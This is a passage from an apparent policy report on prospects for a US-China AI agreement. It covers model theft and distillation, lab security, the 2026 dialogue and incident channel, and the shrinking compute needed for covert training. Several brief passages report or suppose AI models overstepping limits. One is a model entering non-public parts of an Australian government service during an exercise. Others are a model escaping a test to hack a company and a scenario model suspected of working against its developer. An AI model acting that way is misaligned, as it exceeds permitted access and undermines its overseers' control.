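If inspectors find a hidden data centre late, they can still seal it, or another government can bomb it, but somebody may already have copied the model it trained. A copy fits on a few hard drives, and the state could run it on chips elsewhere.

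## How model theft and distillation change the prospects

A state that can't build an advanced model in secret might take one from a rival. It could copy the model's weights, steal the methods behind it, or train its own model on the rival model's answers. How much each would help depends on what the state already has.

### What the taker gets and what it still needs

Stolen weights are useful immediately. In a report for RAND, a research organisation, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that whoever has a leading model's weights can run and adapt it without doing any research. The files can be terabytes in size, but copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

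Someone who steals a model needs few chips to run a single copy. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a model of about a terabyte, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep that many without monitoring. Using the model for research on the scale of a leading company would take many thousands of chips.

A thief can use a stolen training method in every model it trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this makes some methods more valuable than any single model. But the method doesn't come with a working model, and the thief still needs chips, data and good engineers to train one. If methods improve threefold a year, as cited earlier, a company that stole a full year of progress could train a model on about 33,000 chips instead of 100,000. A company with only 1,000 chips might do better to sell the secret.

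Distillation passes on some of a stronger model's skills, such as programming or step-by-step reasoning. A developer that uses it needs a capable model of its own and continued access to the stronger one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes campaigns that collected billions of tokens (fragments of words). Leading models learn from trillions, so the developer still has to do most of the training. It saves mainly on research, because it can copy a skill without running experiments to learn how to produce it. Experiments use most of the computing power at many leading developers, according to Mahmood's April 2026 testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*.

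### What a court has proved and what officials allege

The best-established case is a theft of methods. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages in 2022 and 2023, including details of how Google runs its AI data centres. The case shows that one insider can take a large amount of material from a leading company, but it does not establish how much the documents helped anyone in China.

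Most of the evidence on distillation comes from the companies that complain about it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to Mahmood. By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives a figure of 151 million training queries for Alibaba alone. Anthropic can count suspicious queries in its own logs, but identifying who sent them is harder, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

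The American agencies went further in their September advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their AI development, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as transfer stations, which disguise where requests come from.

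Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1's release in January. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of the entries, but not those that fall outside the agencies' own dates. These inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on every item in the list, though they don't make the central accusation false.

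In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate research method, but they object to the scale, the deception and the breach of the companies' terms of use.

It is also unclear how much Chinese companies gain. Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind American ones, which copying would produce but independent research probably wouldn't. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who testified at the same hearing, accepts that the campaigns are serious but thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and he points to real innovations in Chinese labs' published research (Chan, 2026). A steady gap could also arise if Chinese companies learn from American publications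 and buy comparable chips a little later.

The evidence for stolen weights is much weaker. Mahmood told the committee that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. His source is Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the report on data-centre security that Perrigo described. The insiders' belief doesn't establish that any theft took place, though they could be right, since a skilled thief might leave no trace. The September advisory accuses the six companies of distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

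### How well companies protect their models

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to methods in July 2026. More than 50 participants from AI companies, government and the data-centre industry are working on a standard for level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version of the standard concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that companies have to plan years ahead, so a company that hasn't started will not reach level 5 soon.

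Methods are harder to protect than model weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. A method may be recorded in code and documents and known to dozens of people, and some important methods are simple enough to explain in casual conversation. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought that every class of attacker could exploit spies or careless staff. Protection at the top two security levels would involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel.

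Companies also have reasons to spend too little on security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm from an attack and falls behind competitors that spend less on security. AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety commitments, criticised Anthropic for adding a last-minute exception to one of its security standards. The exception covered insiders who could request access to systems that handle weights.

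Better physical security wouldn't protect a data centre whose equipment was compromised before it arrived. *America's Superintelligence Project* warned that existing supply chains could let China build hidden means of spying or sabotage into American AI sites, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* describes how governments might react to the theft of an AI model. In it, China has gathered millions of chips, about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, at one site, but American software is improving faster. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model.

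The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president approves cyberattacks on the Chinese company. Both countries move forces near Taiwan.

The theft doesn't bring China level for long, because OpenBrain has more compute to build the next model. But it keeps the race close. When OpenBrain's committee has to decide that autumn whether to stop using a system it suspects of working against it, the main argument for continuing is that China is only about two months behind.

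The writers considered a second theft but left it out, partly because China was by then so close that it had less to gain. In another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leading Chinese company is more than six months behind, and China again steals Agent-2. In both scenarios, China steals when the gap is large. These are informed guesses, but they suggest a country with poor security may struggle to keep a long lead.

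### Does theft make a deal look better?

If a rival can steal a lead, the lead is worth less, and the country that holds it should be more willing to give it up in a deal. This would make the American offer, the weakest step in Plan A, more likely.

The best counter-argument is that the leader can instead improve its security without anyone's consent. In their advisory, the agencies recommend that companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly worsen the answers those accounts get, and share information about them. Like the agencies, Anthropic treats theft as a reason to defend the American lead, which it wants Washington to extend.

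Theft also makes a deal less attractive to China, because if it can steal American models, it may be able to keep up without admitting inspectors. Theft should therefore make a deal more likely only if the United States is the more reluctant side and its leaders decide they can't protect their models. So far, American leaders seem to think they can protect them.

### A head start for a covert project

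In the earlier worked examples, a stolen model raised the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 40 to 64 percent and halved the time a covert project would take. Inspectors can't undo a theft from before the treaty, and a government could declare every chip it owned and still keep a copy of the stolen weights.

One objection is that theft gives a cheat a head start only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best one it already has. By Mahmood's figure, Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so a covert project could start from a fairly recent one without stealing anything.

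But a small covert project could take much longer to do seven months of a leading company's work. If it were 14 times slower, as in the earlier estimate, it would need about eight years. A single theft just before a treaty could therefore matter a great deal, even when the two countries look close.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, takes a similar view. It expects leaked weights to speed up covert projects greatly, though a leak would not necessarily be fatal. It says secure weights will probably be necessary once AI matches top human experts. Faster covert projects are the clearest way theft makes an agreement harder, because the parties would have to accept tighter monitoring or a greater risk of cheating.

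### Could fear of theft keep inspectors out?

A foreign inspector in a data centre is close to everything a spy would want. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that governments will refuse inspections for this reason, and RAND's experts think people can leak methods however good the computer security is. Tighter security could make inspections harder to arrange, because a Chinese official would be unlikely to pass the vetting that RAND describes for the top security levels at an American laboratory.

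Fear of theft is a strong reason to keep inspectors away from research, but a weak reason to stop them counting chips. Inspectors can count chips without reading code or talking to engineers, and nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. A company that already controls what leaves its data centre also has less to fear from a visitor. Confidential checks, if engineers finish developing them, could let inspectors verify how the chips are used without seeing the work.

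### What accusations do to the politics

The House committee called its April hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Three months later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Politicians who have accused China of theft would find it hard to vote to allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

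Spying could also damage informal contacts. China-linked hackers posed as former American officials and an Anthropic employee to approach US policy researchers, then tried to get into their cloud accounts (DiMolfetta 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). Such researchers often discuss possible agreements with foreign colleagues before governments do, and they now have more reason to distrust messages from strangers.

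However, the accusations haven't stopped official talks. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation in February, and the House held its hearing in April. The two countries' leaders still agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI. The dispute could itself give the two sides something to negotiate. But a dialogue requires very little of either government, so it is weak evidence that Congress would accept inspections.

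### Whether the effects add up to more or less

The three kinds of taking affect an agreement differently. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| | Leader's advantage | Covert project | Fear of inspectors | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Shrinks sharply until the next model | Large head start | Moderate, since the files are hard to carry out | Probably severe damage if somebody proves it |
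| Stolen methods | Shrinks gradually | Helps if the project has chips | Strong, since visitors can remember ideas | Some damage |
| Distillation | Shrinks somewhat, but the gap persists | Some help while it has access to a stronger model | Little | Damage already visible |

Distillation has probably made an agreement slightly less likely so far. It has angered American politicians, but it hasn't ended the American lead or persuaded the American government to give up that lead in exchange for an agreement.

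A proven theft of model weights could make an agreement more or less likely. If American leaders concluded that they couldn't prevent another theft, they might offer China a deal while they still had something to trade. If they reacted as they do in *AI 2027*, the chance of a deal would fall. Nobody has good evidence about which reaction is more likely.

### Publishing the research

Plan A would leave less to steal because companies would publish nearly all their AI research, including code and experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency. Weights, much of the training data and a few other details would stay secret.

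The plan's main aim is to let outsiders judge whether new models are safe, which is meant to lead to better regulation. Its second aim is to use openness to make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. Having less to steal is a side effect. The plan describes keeping methods from a determined state as "incredibly difficult", so it mostly doesn't attempt it.

The proposal still calls for protecting model weights. Research would take place in data centres that log everything and can send the public only about a megabyte of data a second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 12 days to send, even using the whole connection. Everything sent would also go into a public database, so a thief would have to hide the weights in ordinary traffic. If the weights made up 1 percent of that traffic, sending them would take more than three years. The data centres that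 serve customers also hold the weights, so they would need protection too.

Publication should make inspections easier to accept, because inspectors would see few methods that weren't already public. It would also remove most disputes about stolen methods. Covert projects could use the published research too, but the authors accept that risk because they worry more about bad regulation.

The leading country would give up the most under an agreement. Planned Obsolescence is a blog whose author works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to the blog, the US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to destroy nearly all the value of their secrets. It would also have to give up much of America's lead over China.

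If America's seven-month lead came entirely from better methods, and methods improve threefold each year, publishing them would make China's chips roughly 1.9 times as effective (3^(7/12)). The true gain would be smaller because part of the lead comes from having more chips, but Plan A would probably shrink that chip advantage too.

In return, no company would have to race for secret methods, since competitors would see any advance immediately. This is a better deal for a company in fifth place than for the leader, and the authors expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to object.

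The METR author expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors. That would let the leader keep more secrets, though perhaps not many more. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 percent of progress in methods would leak under full publication. It puts the figure at about 47 percent if researchers worked inside a guarded boundary and only edited reports came out, mainly because the researchers would still go home. Reducing it to 14 percent would, by its estimate, require stopping them from leaving or communicating with anyone outside. The group says its members aren't security experts and that it would like security experts to make their own estimates.

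## What governments have agreed so far

Under Plan A, the United States and China would publish their AI research and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. So far they have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials say the two countries have also agreed on a principle about military decisions. The incident channel is the least demanding kind of agreement, and the two governments were still setting it up in mid-November 2026.

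### One dialogue, announced three times

The current talks are a second attempt. Fudan University traces them to November 2023, when the American and Chinese presidents met in San Francisco and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by one official from the White House and one from the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The two sides also seem to have had different goals. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel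 for managing risk.

No second round followed for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls that gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents the leading systems were causing.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a later statement by China's commerce ministry that the first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. When Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the leaders agreed to "establish" an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's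 *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

A count of announcements would therefore include the dialogue three times. The incident channel was the new element in September. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

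The American officials in charge have also changed. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in 2024. In 2026 the AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman on them. This could help, because trade negotiators can offer something in exchange for a concession on AI. But it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs, and a Treasury official is not an obvious choice to design inspections of data centres.

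### A channel for undefined incidents

Before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House fact sheet on the final agreement doesn't define an incident. On 17 November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

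An incident from June 2026 shows how much depends on the definition. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. Such an intrusion alarms people who worry about losing control of AI. But this one did no obvious harm to American or Chinese security, so under the American proposal Washington might have had no reason to tell Beijing.

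Even a well-designed channel would not show how many chips a country has. Governments would use it to report events that had already happened, and a government with a covert project would have a strong incentive not to report an accident there.

### Did the November exchange take place?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a date for a separate exchange.

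Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They discussed AI, but neither the official Chinese report of the meeting nor Bessent's interview about it the next day mentions a separate session of the dialogue, or any progress on testing methods or the incident channel. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the November exchange.

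The main result, at least in the American account, was an agreement between the two presidents that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Bessent described it this way in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Elsewhere in the interview he described a narrower commitment, covering only "major" military actions and operations. A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

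The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer still. In it, Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the presidents agreed on, and doesn't mention military decisions.

American accounts had claimed more agreement than Chinese ones before. In September the White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's statement still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. That disagreement was harmless, but a similar one over what counts as a declared data centre could cause a treaty to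 fail.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by the end of November neither side had explained how the military principle would work. Outsiders would find it very hard to check compliance, because a military computer looks the same whether or not an officer has to approve its decisions. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have since widened that principle to other military decisions, but they haven't added any way to verify it.

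### Agreements without Washington or Beijing

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

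A promise that doesn't include the two leading AI powers can't restrain the race between them. The companies involved may matter more than the countries, since they include OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced models. If these companies get used to outside testing and sharing alerts, they would have less to change under a later treaty. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when testing is needed.

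On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That oversight could include inspections of data centres if governments wanted it to. But the appeal is not binding, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to take it up.

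The third step is a pact in which the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The reported aims do not include counting one another's chips, and China is not a partner. The pact could still help a future treaty, because governments that have mapped the supply chain would find it easier to track chips through it. It could also convince Beijing that the United States wants to know where chips go mainly to keep them out of China.

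| Date in 2026 | Step | US and China | Place on the ladder | Monitors compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agreement to hold a dialogue on AI | Both | Below the first rung | No |
| September | Agreement to set up an incident channel | Both | First rung, once it works | No |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Neither | First rung, plus voluntary testing | No |
| Mid-November | Nine-government supply-chain pact | US only | Not on the ladder | No |
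| 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | Both, by the American account | Not on the ladder | No |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General's call | Neither has committed itself | Depends on what states negotiate | No |

None of these steps monitors compute. None even reaches the second rung, on which developers would have to give notice of large training runs.

### What Washington says it wants

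The American government wants to avoid accidents and misunderstandings with China and also to stay ahead of it. Bessent says these aims don't conflict. In the interview after Shenzhen, he argued that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

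This works for the steps taken so far, since a hotline doesn't reduce either country's lead, but not for a limit on training, which would deliberately slow the leader, or for inspections that might teach the other side something useful. After agreeing to the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI development (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)).

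In September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the United States was committed to dialogue but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

These statements are objections to global rules, so the American government could sign a deal with one other country to count each other's chips without formally contradicting itself. Bessent also said in his November speech that the need to manage risk in new areas will grow as AI advances. But an official who objects to foreign control of American AI would probably also object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, even under a two-country deal.

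Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy with a licence.

### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese officials speak more warmly about cooperation but are vaguer about what it would involve. In May the foreign ministry said the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Xi called in Shenzhen for coordination on safety risks. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a relationship of "strategic stability", which fits the earlier observation that Beijing values AI talks partly for their effect on the wider relationship.

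None of these statements proposes or rejects declaring chips, admitting inspectors or limiting training. The two governments emphasised different things even on the modest agenda for November. Bessent expected to discuss tests before release and human authority over important decisions, while China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither, according to EconoTimes.

There is therefore much better evidence of American reluctance than of Chinese reluctance, but this doesn't show that China is more willing. As long as the United States opposes binding limits, China can support cooperation in general terms without saying whether it would open its data centres, and only an American offer would test whether it would.

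China has another reason to refuse, even if its officials never state it. If it declared its chips, American officials would learn how well the export controls were working, which smuggling routes had succeeded and how many chips Huawei could make. They could then use this information to tighten the controls. A deal would probably need some guarantee against this, and Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to chip export controls among the questions the two sides still have to settle. China may also be less interested in bargaining for American chips than it was. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because the country was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind.

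There is thus a strong case that neither government will accept limits in the near future, but it rests on what the present leaders say while AI has not yet caused a disaster in either country. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose title continues "Don't count them out either", noted before the September summit that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. A year earlier, American policy had emphasised dominance. By discussing the danger in person, the leaders have at least accepted that it is a matter for the two governments.

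### Pressure at home

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans surveyed said AI was developing too fast.

A president who sought an agreement could point to that majority, but the figure doesn't measure support for compute monitoring. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down unless China does, or not want Chinese officials to have access to American data centres. The opinion may also have little effect on how people vote, and a politician has more to fear from a small group that would change its vote over AI than from a large majority that mildly dislikes it.

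Employees in the AI industry have also petitioned for international coordination on slowing AI, which encouraged Kokotajlo. Their support is valuable because they know the technology and stand to lose money if it slows down. It also weakens the objection that American companies would fight an agreement.

The support that Kokotajlo attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to interpret. A company that backs international coordination in principle gives up nothing until governments negotiate, and it can say it would slow down if its competitors did. Anthropic has also urged Washington to extend the American lead over China, which works against an agreement on equal terms. A company would give better evidence of its support by volunteering one of its data centres for a trial of foreign inspections.

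*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the September agreement followed weeks of calls by prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation of AI. Those calls may have helped produce the incident channel, which lets a leader respond to public worry without requiring anything of the companies. If so, such pressure had limited effect, because the president who agreed to the channel declined to add guardrails.

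### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

A small step is good evidence of a larger one only if governments would be unlikely to take it otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives a 10 percent chance to a US-China agreement with real monitoring by 2035. She thinks that if the two governments were on course for such an agreement, there would be a 90 percent chance of an incident channel by now. If they were not, the chance would still be 70 percent, because a hotline is cheap and useful even to rivals who intend to keep racing. Hearing about the channel should then raise her estimate to:

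(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.125

The news raises her estimate by two and a half percentage points. Now suppose the two governments let each other's inspectors count the chips at one commercial data centre. She might give that a 50 percent chance if they were heading for an agreement but only 5 percent if they weren't. Her estimate of the chance of an agreement would then rise from 10 percent to about 53 percent. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why the steps of 2026 should change a forecast only a little. The governments gave up little by taking them, and none of the steps reveals information that either government would prefer to hide from the other.

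The history of the dialogue is also discouraging. In the three years since the San Francisco meeting, the two countries have agreed on a channel and held two rounds of talks that both the sources and the governments describe as AI talks. A change of American president stopped the process for most of that time. Different officials restarted it in 2026, and any trust built in Geneva was of little use to them.

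Small steps are more useful in themselves than as a sign that an agreement is coming. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable and less dependent on the two leaders. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) use their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, to argue that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis. Officials who already knew whom to call would save time if their governments suddenly wanted an agreement.

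The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described may be the most useful item on the agenda. Plan A's ceiling on AI capability would be meaningless unless both countries measured capability the same way. Shared tests would also give technical staff a reason to work together on something less sensitive than chip counts. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could delay even those.

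Small steps can also replace larger ones. A government with a hotline and a dialogue can tell worried voters that it is dealing with AI, and may feel less need to attempt anything harder. The easiest subjects may also take up most of the effort. George Chen, a consultant who attended the business summit in Shenzhen, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to show results and build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, rather than AI and chip controls, which he considers contentious.

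Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably dominate, since the two sides still have to settle the planned cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January. An announcement that names the channel's staff and defines an incident would complete the first step. The channel's first real use would be more informative. If one government promptly warned the other about an embarrassing failure in its own AI, it would be sharing information it could have hidden, which a compute-monitoring agreement would require both governments to do all the time.

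## How the chance of agreement changes over time

American and Chinese leaders first agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, and it took them almost three more years to agree on an incident channel. A monitored agreement would be much harder to negotiate, and it would have to be in place before AI made it pointless. As AI improves, some developments should make governments more willing to sign, while others will make an agreement harder to check or less attractive.

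### What makes leaders more willing

A warning shot, meaning an alarming but survivable AI incident that changes what leaders are willing to do, could quickly raise the chance of an agreement. The closest so far is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. 80,000 Hours notes that it combined abilities people had already seen separately. Specialists may not have learned much from it, but politicians could now point to a real break-in.

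In September the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that recent incidents of this kind made the timing of the US-China talks critical. It didn't expect a treaty but wanted the two governments to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the pace of AI development. That month the governments announced an incident channel but no measures on pace. The Hugging Face incident had little or no effect on the talks.

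Incidents can also push governments away from an agreement. An intelligence agency might want a model that can escape from a test and hack a company, even though such a model is frightening. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins has already hindered an international framework. As AI becomes more capable, that belief will become more convincing and the danger more obvious.

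Public alarm is growing too, but Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees little sign of a US-China arms-control agreement on AI. Ferguson observes that the public seems to be anticipating harms, such as unemployment, that have not happened yet and may never happen. Mass layoffs would put far more pressure on politicians, though voters might demand job protection and care little about chip inspections.

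Better verification tools would also make an agreement more likely, because governments could accept checks that expose fewer secrets. But Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

### What makes a deal harder to check

Verification involves checking declared chips, which should get easier as engineers finish their devices, and finding undeclared ones, which gets harder as training gets cheaper.

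Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s at the end of 2026. If the number of operations needed keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, the number of H100s needed will also fall quickly. The last column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts.

| End of year | H100s needed | Power at 1 kW each | Would satellites reliably detect the site? |
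|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes |
| 2028 | 11,000 | 11 MW | Barely |
| 2030 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | No |
| 2032 | 140 | 0.14 MW | No |

The real decline might be slower, especially if governments restricted research into better algorithms. A covert project would also need chips for experiments, as well as for training. But at this rate, if an agreement took four years to negotiate, inspectors would have to find sites 81 times smaller than when the talks began. Better methods of training across many small sites would make them even harder to find.

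The number of chips that inspectors could miss is growing too. One percent of the world's stock was about 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and in *AI 2040* it is about 2 million by the start of 2029. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a missing 1 percent in 2029 could do about 245 times as much useful training as a missing 1 percent in 2025 (9.1 times as many H100-equivalents, each 27 times as productive).

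How much this matters depends on what governments fear. If they mainly fear falling behind, the hidden share matters most, and a hidden 1 percent is no more dangerous later than it is now. If they fear that anyone might build AI beyond a certain level, the absolute amount hidden matters, and the same hidden share becomes more dangerous with each year of delay.

Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles and warheads. Counting chips is a substitute for checking the algorithms, but it works less well as the number of chips needed falls.

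A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch statement described an extreme case in which the American and Chinese governments both know of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, and each could use it without the other noticing. The deal would then survive only if both governments refused to use the method, even though each knew the other might. They would need to believe much more strongly in the danger to do this than to sign a treaty that inspectors can enforce.

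One contributor to *AI 2040* would put more weight on restricting the supply of chips and less on suppressing better algorithms. The contributor guesses that restricting supply could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. It would also slow the growth in hidden chips, but it would give up much of the economic growth that is supposed to keep Plan A popular.

### Bargaining positions change too

Each country's interest in a deal depends partly on whether it is ahead. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, opposes treating AI as a weapon that states can count and limit, because it sees AI as a general-purpose technology and the real competition as being over chips, factories and talent. It also argues that because China is behind in several critical areas, it gains from slowing others while it tries to speed up.

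This warning against a deal also supports *AI 2040*'s prediction that China would accept one. Marsh argues that a bigger American lead would make one side keener on a deal and the other less keen. The same applies to any change in the lead, so its effect on the chance of a deal could be close to zero. Fear of losing control of AI, by contrast, can make both sides keener.

The United States may also lose the ability to offer China something valuable. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that economic pressure fails once its target can buy the same thing elsewhere for a similar price, or if the demand affects an interest that the target considers existential. According to the article, an AI rule could avoid both problems for now, but not for long.

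Both conditions for an agreement to monitor compute will probably get worse over time. Access to American chips will be less attractive if Huawei's chips improve, and a country will be more reluctant to let a rival inspect its data centres as its army and economy come to depend more on AI.

Anthropic also thinks a window is closing, but it means the chance to secure a 12-to-24-month American lead. A government that accepts this argument will spend the next two years tightening export controls, which may leave little time or goodwill for negotiating inspections.

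Leaders' willingness to agree may therefore peak too late. They are most likely to accept intrusive inspections after AI has caused a disaster or clearly become powerful enough to cause one. By then, the same progress that frightened them may have made it possible to build dangerous AI with so little compute that the work can be hidden.

### How long negotiations take

The analyst who estimated in 2023 when policy elites would become alarmed used another researcher's estimate of how long an agreement would take after that. That researcher expected a signed US-China agreement on training runs about four years after widespread alarm, with a 90 percent range of two to eight years. The researcher started from the average negotiation time for five groups of past agreements.

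| Past agreements | Weight | Average negotiation |
|---|---|---|
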